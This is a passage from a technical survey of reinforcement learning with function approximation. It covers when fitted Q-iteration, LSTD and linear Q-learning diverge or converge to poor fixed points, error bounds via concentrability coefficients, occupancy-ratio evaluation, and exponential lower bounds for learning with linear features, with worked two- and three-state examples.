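Here P^π is the transition matrix under the policy π and r is the reward vector. With equal weights on the two states, the equation is (2.5 − 3γ)θ = ρ/2, so θ = ρ/(5 − 6γ).

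| γ | FQI multiplies deviations by | LSTD weight | Worst error | Worst error ÷ best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5ρ | ρ | 1.5 |
| 0.83 | 0.996 | 50ρ | 100ρ | 150 |
| 5/6 | 1 | no solution | – | – |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | −2.5ρ | 5ρ | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.188 | −1.06ρ | 2.13ρ | 3.2 |

Divergence and a bad fixed point are therefore different failures. At γ = 0.83, FQI converges, but the error at its limit is 150 times that of the best fit. At γ = 0.9, FQI diverges, although LSTD finds a solution with only 7.5 times the best fit's error. With ρ = 0, LSTD returns the exact answer at every γ except 5/6, while FQI still diverges above 5/6. Bertsekas states the general rule that LSTD needs only an invertible matrix, whereas the iteration needs a contraction.

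At γ = 0.83, the weight passes close to the best fit on its way to the bad limit. Starting from zero, the first two weights are 0.2ρ and 0.399ρ, and both have a worst error of about 0.8ρ, or 1.2 times the best. Every later round makes the estimate worse, though slowly, since the weight halves its distance to 50ρ only every 173 rounds. Stopping after two rounds would give a far smaller error than running to convergence.

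Large errors can also arise when a feature fits the true values almost perfectly, as in a two-state example from Kolter's 2011 paper *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD*. From either state, the next state is equally likely to be the first or the second, γ is 0.99, and the true values are 1 and 1.05. If the feature is 1 in the first state and 1.051 in the second, some weight fits both values to within 0.0005. When the two states supply equal shares of the data, LSTD has a worst error of 0.0016. When the first state supplies 71 per cent, the LSTD weight is 3.68 and the worst error is about 2.8, more than 5,000 times the best possible. The error grows without limit as the first state's share approaches 71.14 per cent, where the matrix in the LSTD equation becomes singular.

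### Data from the policy's own long run

In Kolter's example, the error stays small when the data are split equally between the states because the policy also visits them equally often in the long run. Data are on-policy when they come from the long-run state distribution of the policy being evaluated, and off-policy otherwise. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in the mid-1990s that on-policy data restore the contraction.

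Let μ be the long-run distribution over state-action pairs. If a pair has distribution μ, so does the pair that follows it. Now take two guesses Q and Q′ that differ by v. After one application of T^π, they differ by γ times the expected value of v at the next pair. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and the next pair again has distribution μ, so

‖T^πQ − T^πQ′‖_μ ≤ γ‖Q − Q′‖_μ

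The projection does not increase distances in this norm, so the combined operator ΠT^π is a contraction by γ. The projected equation therefore has exactly one solution, Q̂, and FQI converges to it.

The error bound takes one more step. The difference between Q^π and Q̂ has two parts. One is Q^π − ΠQ^π, which is at right angles to the linear class, and the other is ΠQ^π − Q̂, which lies inside it. Since Q^π = T^πQ^π and Q̂ = ΠT^πQ̂, Pythagoras' theorem gives

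‖Q^π − Q̂‖_μ² = ‖Q^π − ΠQ^π‖_μ² + ‖ΠT^πQ^π − ΠT^πQ̂‖_μ²
≤ ‖Q^π − ΠQ^π‖_μ² + γ²‖Q^π − Q̂‖_μ²

and moving the last term to the left gives

‖Q^π − Q̂‖_μ ≤ ‖Q^π − ΠQ^π‖_μ / √(1−γ²)

The approximation factor is at most 2.3 for γ = 0.9 and 7.1 for γ = 0.99. The triangle inequality alone would give 1/(1−γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. Bertsekas still considers the bound quite conservative and points to sharper ones that depend on the features and transitions. These also apply in some cases without a contraction.

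In the two-state problem, an agent ends up in the second state and stays there, so on-policy data come entirely from that state. FQI then multiplies the weight by γ each round and converges. It can also converge when some data come from the first state, but that share must be smaller as γ grows. More than two-thirds of the data must come from the second state at γ = 0.9, and more than 96 per cent at γ = 0.99. With purely on-policy data, LSTD returns θ = 0, which is exact in the second state and wrong by ρ in the first. The weighted norm does not count this error, because the first state has zero weight in the long-run distribution.

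To bound the error at every state, we need to know that the data cover all directions of the feature space. Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, proves such a bound for on-policy TD. If some linear function lies within ε of the true value function everywhere and every feature is at most 1 in absolute value, the worst error of the limit is at most

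ε · (1 + ((2−γ)/(1−γ)) · √(d/σ))

where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ under the data. For γ = 0.99, d = 10 and σ = 0.1, the factor is 1,011. Much of this comes from the triangle inequality in the proof. The sharper on-policy bound would reduce the 101 that multiplies the square root to about 8, and the whole factor to about 82.

Kara mainly studies learners whose observations do not form a Markov process, such as a robot that sees only part of its surroundings. TD still converges if the process settles into stable long-run frequencies and its dependence on the past fades quickly enough. The contraction argument still holds because it requires only that one observation and the next have the same long-run distribution. The limit is the projected fixed point of an artificial Markov process with the same one-step frequencies. The bound above therefore limits the distance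 between this fixed point and the values of the artificial process. How far those values are from the true ones depends on how much the omitted history matters. Kara bounds this extra error for partially observed problems in which the agent remembers a fixed number of recent observations.

### Averages in place of least squares

Another remedy keeps the maximum norm and replaces the projection. An average is never larger than the largest number in it, so a fitting step that only takes averages cannot undo the contraction. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy followed their counterexample with the simplest such method, state aggregation, which divides the states into groups and stores one value per group. Each update moves a group's value towards an average of its members' Bellman updates.

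Let e be the largest difference in true optimal value between two states in the same group. A group's stored value differs from a member's true value for two reasons. The estimate of the next state's value is wrong, which adds at most γ times the current worst error, and the group averages over different true values, which adds at most e. The worst error is therefore at most e/(1−γ). In the group where the difference is e, even the best constant has a worst error of e/2, so the approximation factor is at most 2/(1−γ).

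Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that the bound is tight, and the two-state problem with reward ρ attains it. If both states are in one group and all samples come from the first, the stored value w satisfies w = ρ + γw, so it is ρ/(1−γ), while the true value of the second state is 0. At γ = 0.99 the error is 100ρ, although the true values differ by only ρ. In their test problem, Tetris, states were grouped by the wall's height and number of holes, and γ was 0.9999, so the bound allows an error of 10,000e. They called this wide margin distressing but expected the errors in real problems to be far smaller.

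Gordon identified the general class of such methods, called averagers, around the same time. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) extends the idea to a possibly infinite set of features and to data from a single trajectory. The features must be nonnegative and sum to at most 1 for each state-action pair, and each new weight must be a weighted average of Bellman updates. The iteration then contracts by γ in the maximum norm. Its limit differs from Q* by at most 1/(1−γ) times the representation error, which is the error left after averaging Q* into weights and rebuilding it from them. The representation error can exceed ε because averaging may not find the best fit.

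The two-state problem fits this scheme if we halve the features to 1/2 and 1 and replace least squares with an average that puts weight 1/3 on the first state and 2/3 on the second. The limit is θ = ρ/(3(1−γ)). At γ = 0.83 the averager's worst error is 1.96ρ, compared with 100ρ for LSTD, but at γ = 0.99 it is 33ρ, compared with 2.13ρ for LSTD. Averaging guarantees convergence and a bounded error factor, but it can be much less accurate on a given problem than a method with neither guarantee.

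### Minimising the Bellman residual

A learner can also choose the weights that make the Bellman residual T^πΦθ − Φθ as small as possible in the weighted norm. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it always has a solution. In the two-state problem with equal weights, the residuals are ρ − (1−2γ)θ and −2(1−γ)θ, and the best weight is

θ = (1−2γ)ρ / ((1−2γ)² + 4(1−γ)²)

The denominator is never zero. At γ = 0.83 the weight is −1.2ρ and the worst error is 2.4ρ, which is 3.6 times the smallest worst error any weight can achieve, compared with 150 times for LSTD. Over all values of γ, this factor is at most about 3.62.

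Scherrer's 2010 paper *Should One Compute the Temporal Difference Fix Point or Minimize the Bellman Residual?* compares the temporal-difference (TD) solution with Bellman residual minimisation. It gives examples in which each beats the other, and proves a performance guarantee for residual minimisation that the TD solution lacks in general. In Scherrer's simulations the TD solution was usually slightly better, but it was sometimes so bad that it was worse on average. Both methods project the true value function onto the linear class at an oblique angle, and large errors arise when the direction of projection is nearly parallel to the class.

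With on-policy data, TD has the better bound. The residual inequalities of the previous section also hold in the weighted norm in this case, so residual minimisation has an approximation factor of at most (1+γ)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 this bound is 199, compared with 7.1 for TD.

Sampling also makes residual minimisation harder. The learner has to square a residual that contains an average over next states. If it squares the difference for one sampled transition instead, the expected result also includes the variance of the estimate at the next state, and minimising it favours functions that vary too little. The usual fix is to draw two independent next states from the same state-action pair, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with recorded data. Bertsekas attributes the method's lower popularity to the need for a second sample and to its greater sensitivity to noise.

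### Looking n steps ahead

Since the projection stretches by a fixed factor, a learner can compensate by shrinking more before each projection. The n-step Bellman operator adds up n discounted rewards and only then uses the current estimate, with discount γⁿ. It has the same fixed point Q^π, but contracts by γⁿ in the maximum norm. Lim and Lee (2025), in *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that the projected n-step operator is a contraction in the maximum norm once γⁿ‖Π‖∞ < 1. Its fixed point Q̂_n then satisfies, in our notation,

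‖Q̂_n − Q^π‖∞ ≤ ‖ΠQ^π − Q^π‖∞ / (1 − γⁿ‖Π‖∞)

The proof repeats the one for averagers, with γⁿ‖Π‖∞ in place of γ. The numerator, which is the largest error of the least-squares fit to the true function, is at most (1 + ‖Π‖∞)ε, because Π leaves the best uniform fit unchanged and enlarges the remaining error by a factor of at most ‖Π‖∞.

In the two-state problem, the n-step solution is θ = ρ/(5 − 6γⁿ). At γ = 0.83, the worst error is 100ρ with one step, 2.3ρ with two, and 0.75ρ with ten, which is 1.13 times the smallest achievable. The n needed to make γⁿ‖Π‖∞ less than 1 grows only logarithmically with ‖Π‖∞. At γ = 0.99, a norm of 1.2 requires 19 steps and a norm of 100 requires 459.

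Below that threshold, a longer look-ahead can increase the error. At γ = 0.99, the one-step solution has a worst error of 2.13ρ. With 18 steps, γⁿ is 0.8345, very close to the critical value of 5/6, and the error is 282ρ. With 19 steps, the contraction condition holds, but the error is still about 47ρ, and it falls to 1.5ρ only at around 50 steps. Lim and Lee describe a related case in which a matrix condition that guarantees convergence of TD holds for n steps but fails for n + 1.

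If the data came from a different policy, the learner also has to correct for the difference. Lim and Lee use importance sampling, which multiplies each update by the probability of the sequence of actions under the evaluated policy, divided by its probability under the data policy. If the evaluated policy always takes one particular action and the data policy takes it half the time, the ratio over 19 steps is 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, on the rare sequences where every action matches, and zero on all others. The approximation error shrinks, but the learner needs far more data to control the sampling error.

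### The greedy maximum

So far the policy has been fixed, so the projected equation has been linear in θ, with exactly one solution unless its matrix is singular. Learning Q* uses the operator T, whose maximum makes the equation piecewise linear. The greedy policy for each θ selects one linear equation, but its solution may have a different greedy policy.

The state with actions A and B shows what can go wrong. Let both actions return to the same state and pay 1−γ, so that both have true value 1 as before. With equal data on the two actions, the projected equation is

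2.5θ = 1.5(1−γ) + 1.5γ · max(θ, 2θ)

At γ = 0.9 the equation has no solution. If θ is positive, the greedy action is B and the equation becomes −0.2θ = 0.15, which requires θ = −0.75. If θ is negative, the greedy action is A and the equation becomes 1.15θ = 0.15, which requires θ to be about 0.13. Both results contradict the assumed sign of θ. Starting from θ = 0, FQI sets θ to 0.06 + 1.08θ each round, so θ grows without limit.

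Changing the reward from 0.1 to −0.1 for both actions gives the equation two solutions, θ = 0.75 and θ = −0.13. At θ = 0.75, the learner assigns positive values to actions whose rewards are always negative. FQI converges to θ = −0.13 when started from zero, but diverges when started anywhere above 0.75. Adding a constant to all rewards never changes which policy is best, but here it changes the number of solutions from none to two.

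#### When linear Q-learning converges

Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, give a condition that excludes such behaviour. They compare the average of φφᵀ over the data with the average when the agent instead takes greedy actions for some θ. Linear Q-learning converges to a solution of the projected equation if the first average is more than 2γ² times the second in every direction and for every θ. They acknowledge that this condition will seldom hold in practice. When all actions have features of the same length, it requires γ < 0.71. In the example with A and B it requires γ < 0.56, although the projected equation has a unique solution and FQI converges for every γ below 5/6.

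The condition fails because the actions in the data differ from those of the greedy policy, so it helps to collect data by mostly following the greedy policy. Kara reports a recent result by Meyn that under ε-greedy exploration, where the agent usually takes the greedy action and otherwise a random one, the projected equation has at least one solution and the weights stay bounded. In the example with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0.1, if the agent explores 10 per cent of the time and θ is positive, 95 per cent of the data concern B. The equation now has the solution θ = 0.57, which gives predictions of 0.57 and 1.15. The worst error is 0.43, compared with the best possible 0.33.

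Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give a sharper test for data from a fixed distribution. They show that the average update of linear Q-learning multiplies the distance to a fixed point by a matrix that depends on a policy, and that this policy may change from step to step. Each deterministic policy π contributes one matrix,

A_π = I − αΦᵀDΦ + αγΦᵀDP^πΦ

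The joint spectral radius of this family is the fastest long-run growth rate per step of any product of its matrices. If it is below 1, the projected equation has exactly one solution and the averaged recursion converges to it from any starting point. In the example with A and B, the two matrices are the numbers 1 − α(2.5 − 1.5γ) and 1 − α(2.5 − 3γ). For small step sizes, both lie between 0 and 1 exactly when γ < 5/6, so the test gives the true boundary in this example.

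It is not exact in general, because it allows sequences of policies that the algorithm would never produce. In one of Lee and Lim's examples, a single state has two actions with features 1 and −2, and the two multipliers are 0.397 and −1.304. Repeating the second multiplier would cause divergence, but the algorithm applies it only when the weight is negative. One application makes the weight positive, after which the algorithm uses 0.397 at every step and converges.

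Linear Q-learning and FQI can behave differently with the same features and data. With features 1 and −10, FQI multiplies the weight by about −4 each round and diverges, while Q-learning with a suitable step size reaches the solution in one step. In another example, with a single feature of 10 and a step size of 0.5, Q-learning diverges and FQI converges. In both cases, the diverging updates move toward the solution but overshoot it, so smaller steps prevent the divergence. Smaller steps do not help in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example, where every step moves away from the solution.

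Convergence still does not guarantee accuracy. For A and B at γ = 0.83, Lee and Lim's condition holds with a small step size, and the unique solution is θ = 25.5. This gives estimates of 25.5 and 51 for two actions whose true values are both 1. The worst error is 50, again 150 times the best possible.

### Noise in continuous time

Mou (2026), in *Continuous-time reinforcement learning*, bounds this factor for control with off-policy data by assuming a different structure, in which the state follows a diffusion, a continuous path with random noise acting at every moment. The agent observes the state and chooses actions at intervals of length η. If β is the discount rate per unit of time, the discount per step is γ = exp(−βη), which tends to 1 as η shrinks, so even the on-policy factor 1/√(1−γ²) grows without limit. For β = 1, it is 7.1 at η = 0.01 and 71 at η = 0.0001.

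Mou assumes ellipticity, meaning that the noise acts in every direction with at least some minimum strength. Such noise smooths the expected future value, which makes the Bellman equation stable in a norm that measures both a function and its gradient. Mou approximates the value function separately from the advantage function, which is the gain from an action relative to the policy that collected the data. In these norms, the error of the projected solution is at most a constant times the best approximation error, plus a constant times √η, and neither constant grows as η shrinks.

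The theorem requires smooth function classes, enough variety of actions in the data and a discount rate above a threshold that depends on the problem, so it does not cover agents that plan very far ahead. The ordinary projected iteration may still diverge under these assumptions. Mou's algorithm therefore limits how far the value function can move in each round, measured in the norm that includes the gradient. Its iterates approach the projected solution at a geometric rate until the error is of order √η.

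## From worst-case to average error, 2003 to 2026

The worst-case bound on the policy loss, 2γε/(1−γ)², requires every update to be accurate to within ε at every state. Least squares instead minimises the average squared error on the data, and its largest error can be hundreds of times its average error. *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) gives the example of a chain of N states. The agent tries to move left or right, succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise stays put. The two end states are absorbing and give a reward of 1 at every step, and all other states give 0. The learner runs value iteration from zero and fits each update with a straight line in the state number.

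The first update equals 1 at the two ends and 0 elsewhere. The line with the smallest maximum error is the constant 1/2, which is off by 1/2 everywhere, however long the chain. The least-squares line is the constant 2/N, and its error in the weighted norm, with equal weight on all states, is √(2N−4)/N. For a million states this is 0.0014, because the fit is far off only at the two ends and almost exact elsewhere. Every later estimate is also a constant, with the same errors. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 1/2, the worst-case bound on the policy loss is 90, although no policy can lose more than 10.

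### Following an error through the transitions

In work that began in 2003, Munos kept the error analysis at the level of individual states and took a norm only at the end. Let V_k be the estimate of the state values after k updates, and write V_{k+1} = TV_k + e_{k+1}, where e_{k+1} lists the fitting error at each state. The maximum in T makes errors hard to follow, but two fixed policies bracket it. Let π* be an optimal policy and π_k the greedy policy for V_k. T takes the best action, so TV_k is at least T^{π*}V_k. No policy beats the optimal one, so V* is at least T^{π_k}V*. At every state, therefore,

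γP^{π_k}(V* − V_k) − e_{k+1} ≤ V* − V_{k+1} ≤ γP^{π*}(V* − V_k) − e_{k+1}

where P^π is the transition matrix of π. Both sides are linear in V* − V_k, so repeating the step only multiplies matrices. Adding the cost of acting greedily at the end, and leaving out a term from the initial guess that shrinks to zero, gives

V* − V^{π_n} ≤ (I − γP^{π_n})⁻¹ Σ_{j=1}^{n} γ^{n−j+1} [ (P^{π*})^{n−j+1} + P^{π_n}P^{π_{n−1}}⋯P^{π_j} ] |e_j|

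Row x of (P^{π*})^m is the probability distribution over the agent's state m steps after it leaves x under the optimal policy. Row x of the other product is the corresponding distribution for an agent that follows the greedy policies from newest to oldest. An error at state y therefore affects the loss at x only to the extent that one of these agents reaches y from x. The inverse in front equals I + γP^{π_n} + (γP^{π_n})² + …, which accounts for the agent following the final policy forever.

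If every error is at most ε, the products cannot enlarge it, and the two geometric sums give the worst-case bound again.

### From the agent's states to the data

The inequality weights errors by the states that an agent will visit, while regression controls errors weighted by the data distribution μ. The concentrability coefficient converts one weighting into the other. Let ν be the distribution of starting states over which we judge the final policy. For each m, compare the probability of being in a state m steps after starting from ν with that state's probability under μ, and let c(m) be the largest ratio over all states and all sequences of m policies. Munos combines these ratios into a weighted average,

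C = (1−γ)² Σ_{m≥1} m γ^{m−1} c(m)

The sum in the pointwise inequality is 2γ/(1−γ)² times a weighted average of the errors at future states. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and using μ in place of the future-state probabilities costs a factor of at most C. If every update has an error of at most ε in the weighted norm, then in the limit

‖V* − V^{π_n}‖_ν ≤ (2γ/(1−γ)²) · √C · ε

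If the fit minimises the average p-th power of the error, the factor √C becomes C^{1/p}. As p grows, this factor tends to 1 and the norm tends to the maximum norm, which gives the worst-case bound as a limit. The on-policy argument for evaluating a single policy is the special case where ν and μ both equal the policy's long-run distribution, so every ratio is 1.

In Munos's chain, with ν and μ uniform, always moving left concentrates the agent fastest, and c(m) is at most 1 + 0.9m. At γ = 0.9 this gives C ≤ 18.1 for a chain of any length. With a million states, the bound on the loss is about 1.1, compared with 90 before.

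This bounds only the average loss over starting states. Munos also bounds the loss from every starting state, but with a larger coefficient, the largest ratio of a one-step transition probability to μ. In the chain, each trap state returns to itself with probability 1, so this coefficient is N and the bound is as uninformative as the worst-case one.

### One rarely sampled state

A three-state problem shows how the coefficient can cancel the benefit of averaging. From the start state, one door leads to a room that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step forever. The other door gives a reward of 0.01 once and leads to an empty room, which gives no reward. The class has one feature for the start state and another equal to 1 in both rooms, so it must give the rooms the same value. Half the data come from the rewarding room, one transition in 10,000 from the empty room, and the rest from the start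 state.

At γ = 0.9, the fitted value of both rooms settles just below 5. The agent therefore picks the empty room for the extra 0.01 and loses 4.49 of the 4.5 available. Each update is wrong by about 0.5 in the empty room and almost exact elsewhere, so its weighted error is 0.005. But a policy can reach the empty room with certainty, so C = 10,000. Multiplying the weighted error by √C = 100 gives 0.5, the same as the worst-case error, so the bound is again 90.

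A separate feature for the empty room would remove the misfit, but the learner would still need data from that room. The chance that none of 10,000 transitions comes from it is 37 per cent.

The largest ratio is a crude summary when the agent rarely visits the state where it occurs. In *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010) replace it with the root mean square of the ratio under the data distribution. Suppose the second door leads to the empty room 1 per cent of the time and to the paying room otherwise. The largest ratio is then 100, which contributes a factor of 10 to the bound, while the root-mean-square ratio is 1.7.

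The gain disappears if the agent ends up in a single state. With uniform data on N states, the largest ratio is then N and the root-mean-square ratio is √N. The older bound takes the square root of the largest ratio, and the bound of Farahmand and colleagues uses the root-mean-square ratio directly, so both grow as √N. Their paper instead describes an improvement from order √N to order N^{1/4}.

Their analysis also weights errors by age, with an error's weight multiplied by γ at each later update. At γ = 0.9, an error made 44 updates before the end has about 1 per cent of the weight of an error made in the last update. They recommend using more samples, or a richer function class, for the last updates.

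### Inherent Bellman error and extra features

So far ε has been the actual error of the updates. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, replace it with the inherent Bellman error ε_BE, now measured in the weighted norm. Given enough simulated transitions, the loss of their algorithm is, with high probability, at most 2γ√C·ε_BE/(1−γ)² plus an arbitrarily small amount.

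The theorem requires a class of bounded functions. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state counterexample, the weights are unbounded and ε_BE is infinite, so the bound does not rule out divergence, even though the class contains the true values.

In the earlier chain without rewards, adding a feature destroyed completeness but left the fit to the true values unchanged. The inherent Bellman error can also grow while the fit improves, as in the two-state problem with a reward of 1 in the first state and γ = 0.9, where the true values are 1 and 0. The table uses the weighted norm with equal weight on both states and limits predictions to between −10 and 10.

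| Features | Error of the best fit to the true values | Inherent Bellman error |
|---|---|---|
| None (the class contains only zero) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One feature, equal to 1 and 2 | 0.63 | 3.61 |
| One indicator feature per state | 0 | 0 |

With no features, the class contains one function, so the learner has to fit only one Bellman update. Adding the single feature brings in estimates as large as 5 in the first state and 10 in the second, and the Bellman update of that largest estimate is 10 and 9. No prediction may exceed 10, so the closest function in the class is the old estimate, which is 5 too low in the first state and 1 too high in the second. The class now fits the true values better, but it also contains many functions whose updates it fits badly.

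For classes that group states and give each group one value per action, Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, state that ε_BE is zero exactly when states in the same group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group. The rewards must match because the update of the zero function is the reward itself. The probabilities must match because otherwise the update of some other function in the class would differ between states in the same group. Splitting a group can therefore break completeness, because states in another group may have different probabilities of moving to each of the new parts.

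Munos and Szepesvári show that the learner can drive the error to zero by enlarging the class as the data grow, if the rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state. T then turns every bounded function, however irregular, into one whose slope stays below a fixed limit, so a class that can approximate all functions with that slope limit has a small ε_BE. Approximating them all may take many features.

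### How strong is bounded concentrability?

Chen and Jiang use a simpler coefficient, C, which is the largest ratio of the probability that any policy reaches a state-action pair at any step to that pair's probability in the data. They prove that, under completeness, fitted Q-iteration needs a number of transitions proportional to C and to 1/(1−γ)⁴.

Chen and Jiang also show that a small C restricts the problem as well as the data. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of 30 steps and ends at one of 2^30 leaves, about a billion, only one of which gives a reward. No distribution can give every leaf more than a billionth of the data, so C is at least a billion even for the best possible dataset. They prove an exponential lower bound for problems with known, deterministic transitions and unknown rewards, even when the function classes satisfy realizability and completeness. An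 exploring agent could collect any such dataset itself. Since no exploring agent can find the reward efficiently, no fixed dataset can make the problem easy.

The condition holds in some large problems. If a small number of hidden states generates the observations, C need not grow with the number of observations. For each hidden state, some policy and step reach it with the highest probability. If the data are an equal mixture of the distributions from these policies and steps, with actions chosen uniformly, C is at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions, or 100 for 20 hidden states and 5 actions. Noise in the transitions also helps keep C small by preventing any policy from concentrating on a few states. C can be small in deterministic problems too. For example, Munos's C is 1 if every policy permutes the states and μ and ν are uniform.

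Another approach, taken by Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, is to require the data to cover only one good policy. Their algorithm searches over occupancies, where a policy's occupancy is the share of discounted time it spends at each state-action pair. It maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the data distribution, using one function class for the ratio of occupancy to data and another for the values. It does not need completeness if these classes contain the ratio and the value function that solve the penalised problem.

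The extra assumption about ratios matters because Foster and colleagues proved in 2021 that coverage and realizable values alone are not enough. The penalty also matters. Suppose two actions are equally good, but one leads to a state the data never cover, where the agent must pick the right action to earn its reward. Zhan and colleagues show that without the penalty, the algorithm may choose that action and then guess in the uncovered state, even with infinite data.

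### Fitting the ratio of distributions

Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, use ratios to evaluate a fixed policy π, rather than to find a good one. Let d be the occupancy of π and ω = d/μ its ratio to the data distribution. The value of π, multiplied by 1−γ, is the average of ω·r over the data, so a learner that knows ω can evaluate π by reweighting recorded rewards. The occupancy satisfies a Bellman equation of its own, which runs forward in time from the initial distribution d₀:

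d = (1−γ)d₀ + γ dP^π

Their method, FORE, repeatedly applies the right-hand side to the current guess and fits the resulting ratio. With linear features, the candidates have the form exp(φ·β), scaled to average 1 over the data. The fit minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This minimisation is convex in the weights β and requires only averages over starting points and recorded transitions.

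Passing two distributions through the same transitions never increases the KL divergence between them, and mixing both with the same d₀ multiplies it by at most γ. If the class contains the true ratio, fitting in the same divergence cannot move the guess farther away from it. Temporal-difference learning with on-policy data is stable for a similar reason, since the update and the fit use the same measure of distance. After K rounds, the divergence between the estimate and the true ratio is at most

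γ^K × (initial divergence) + B·ε_KL/(1−γ)

where ε_KL is the smallest divergence between a member of the class and the true ratio, and B depends on how widely the fitted log-ratios vary.

The standard bound for fitted evaluation contains ε_BE, which depends on how well the class fits the update of every member, while ε_KL in FORE's bound depends only on how well the class fits the final answer. The bounds also depend differently on the horizon. With values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the approximation term is of order ε_BE/(1−γ) in the standard bound and √(ε_KL/(1−γ)) in FORE's. At γ = 0.99, these are 100·ε_BE and 10·√ε_KL. Either bound can be smaller in a given problem, because the two errors measure the fit to different objects.

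Weighting the regression by the estimated ratio can also fix ordinary fitted evaluation. Because d includes γdP^π, T^π contracts by √γ in the norm weighted by d, and projection in that norm preserves the contraction. With a linear class and the exact ratio, the approximation factor is at most 1/√(1−γ), or 10 at γ = 0.99. Error in the estimated ratio adds a term that is zero under completeness.

In the two-state problem with reward ρ and γ = 0.83, LSTD with equal data on both states had a worst error of 100ρ. If the agent starts in the first state, its occupancy is 0.17 there and 0.83 in the second. Weighting by these occupancies gives θ = ρ/(1+2γ) = 0.38ρ and a worst error of 0.75ρ, close to the best possible 0.67ρ. The same feature, with values 1 and 2, also represents the required ratio exactly if its weight β is 1.59. With only two states, though, one weight can fit any positive ratio,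 so this is not evidence that ratios are easier to fit than values.

FORE still depends on coverage, through B. In the three-state problem, the policy that goes to the empty room has a ratio of about 9,000 in that room and 0.2 at the start, a difference of 10.7 in the logarithm. (The theory also requires a positive ratio, so the learner has to drop the data from the paying room, which this policy never visits.) The constants in the finite-sample theorem grow with powers of 1 + e^{2R}, where R is the largest deviation of a log-ratio from its average. At R = 10.7, 1 + e^{2R} is about two billion.

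If the data don't cover every state-action pair the policy visits, van der Laan and Kallus estimate only the occupancy before the first uncovered pair. For rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's scaled value is at least the reward collected before that pair and at most that reward plus the share of discounted time from that pair onward. With no data from the empty room, the range for the policy that goes there is 0.001 to 0.901, and its true scaled value is 0.001.

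## The square root of the dimension, 2019 to 2020

The bounds so far take the error per update or the distribution of data as given. A learner with a simulator can choose where to sample, and might use this freedom to keep the error small. In 2019 Du and colleagues proved that, even with this freedom, accurate features are not enough to find a good policy with a number of samples polynomial in the horizon H and the number of features d. Features are accurate here if, for every policy π, some weighted sum of them is within ε of Q^π at every state-action pair.

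### One rewarding leaf

Their problem is a deterministic binary tree like the one in the previous section, with H levels, two actions and 2^(H−1) leaves, one of which gives a reward of 1. The learner knows everything except which leaf that is, and each trajectory tests one leaf. With H = 20 there are 524,288 leaves, and the learner must test at least 471,859 of them to succeed with probability 0.9 wherever the reward is.

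Du and colleagues found features that fit the problem well but do not shorten this search, although features are meant to let the learner generalise from one leaf to others. They assign each state a random vector of length 1. Two such vectors in m dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Their inner product is typically about 1/√m, and the chance that it exceeds ε falls exponentially in mε². With m = 8 ln(n)/ε² dimensions, the probability is at least one half that every pair among n random vectors has an inner product between −ε and ε. For a fixed ε, the number of vectors is therefore exponential in the number of dimensions. For a million states and ε = 0.1, about 11,000 dimensions are enough. Each state-action pair has two blocks of features, one per action, with the state's vector in the block of the chosen action and zeros in the other. This gives d ≈ 22,000 features for about two million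 pairs.

These features fit the Q-function of every policy π to within ε. At each level h of the tree, only one state-action pair, (s_h, a_h), lies on the path to the rewarding leaf. Q^π is zero at every other pair, because the reward is out of reach from there. At (s_h, a_h), Q^π equals the probability q that the policy makes all the remaining choices correctly. If the weights for level h are q·φ(s_h, a_h), the prediction at (s_h, a_h) is exactly q, because the feature vector has length 1. At every other pair, the prediction is q times an inner product of at most ε in absolute value, so it is within ε of the true value of zero.

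This works wherever the reward is, with the same features. The random vectors were there before anyone placed the reward, so they carry no information about its position. Knowing that a good linear fit exists rules out no leaf. The number of trajectories a learner needs is therefore at least of order

min( number of states, 2^H, exp(dε²/16) )

The third term comes from the dimension count. A tree of H levels needs d = 16 ln(2)·H/ε² features, so 2^H = exp(dε²/16). If d is smaller, the same argument applies to a shorter tree. The bound becomes exponential in H once ε exceeds a constant times √(H/d).

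Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a mismatch of distributions, not to finding a route through the states, since the learner knows all the transitions. A modest number of samples would be enough if the data came from one fixed distribution and the learner only had to predict well on that distribution. But the distribution that matters depends on where the reward is, which the learner does not know. A single expert trajectory would identify that distribution.

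#### Good models and good policies

Two variants of the tree show that other kinds of good representation also fail. In the first, the features approximate every individual transition probability and reward to within ε, and the exponential bound still holds. This condition is weak because a row of the transition matrix has one entry for every possible next state. Errors of 0.1 in each of a million entries can add up to 100,000, while the true entries add up to 1. If the *sum* of the errors in each row is small, some algorithms need only polynomially many samples.

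The second variant uses a single feature, equal to +1 for one action and −1 for the other. On each level the agent's choice matters in only one state, because both actions have value zero in all the others. A weight of the right sign on that level picks the correct action in that state, so the optimal policy is exactly linear in one feature. The learner still needs on the order of 2^H trajectories, because each leaf corresponds to a different combination of signs. Searching a class that contains the optimal policy can therefore be as hard as searching the whole tree. Du and colleagues also prove a version in which the linear rule separates the right action from the wrong one by a fixed margin.

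### The search for one good action

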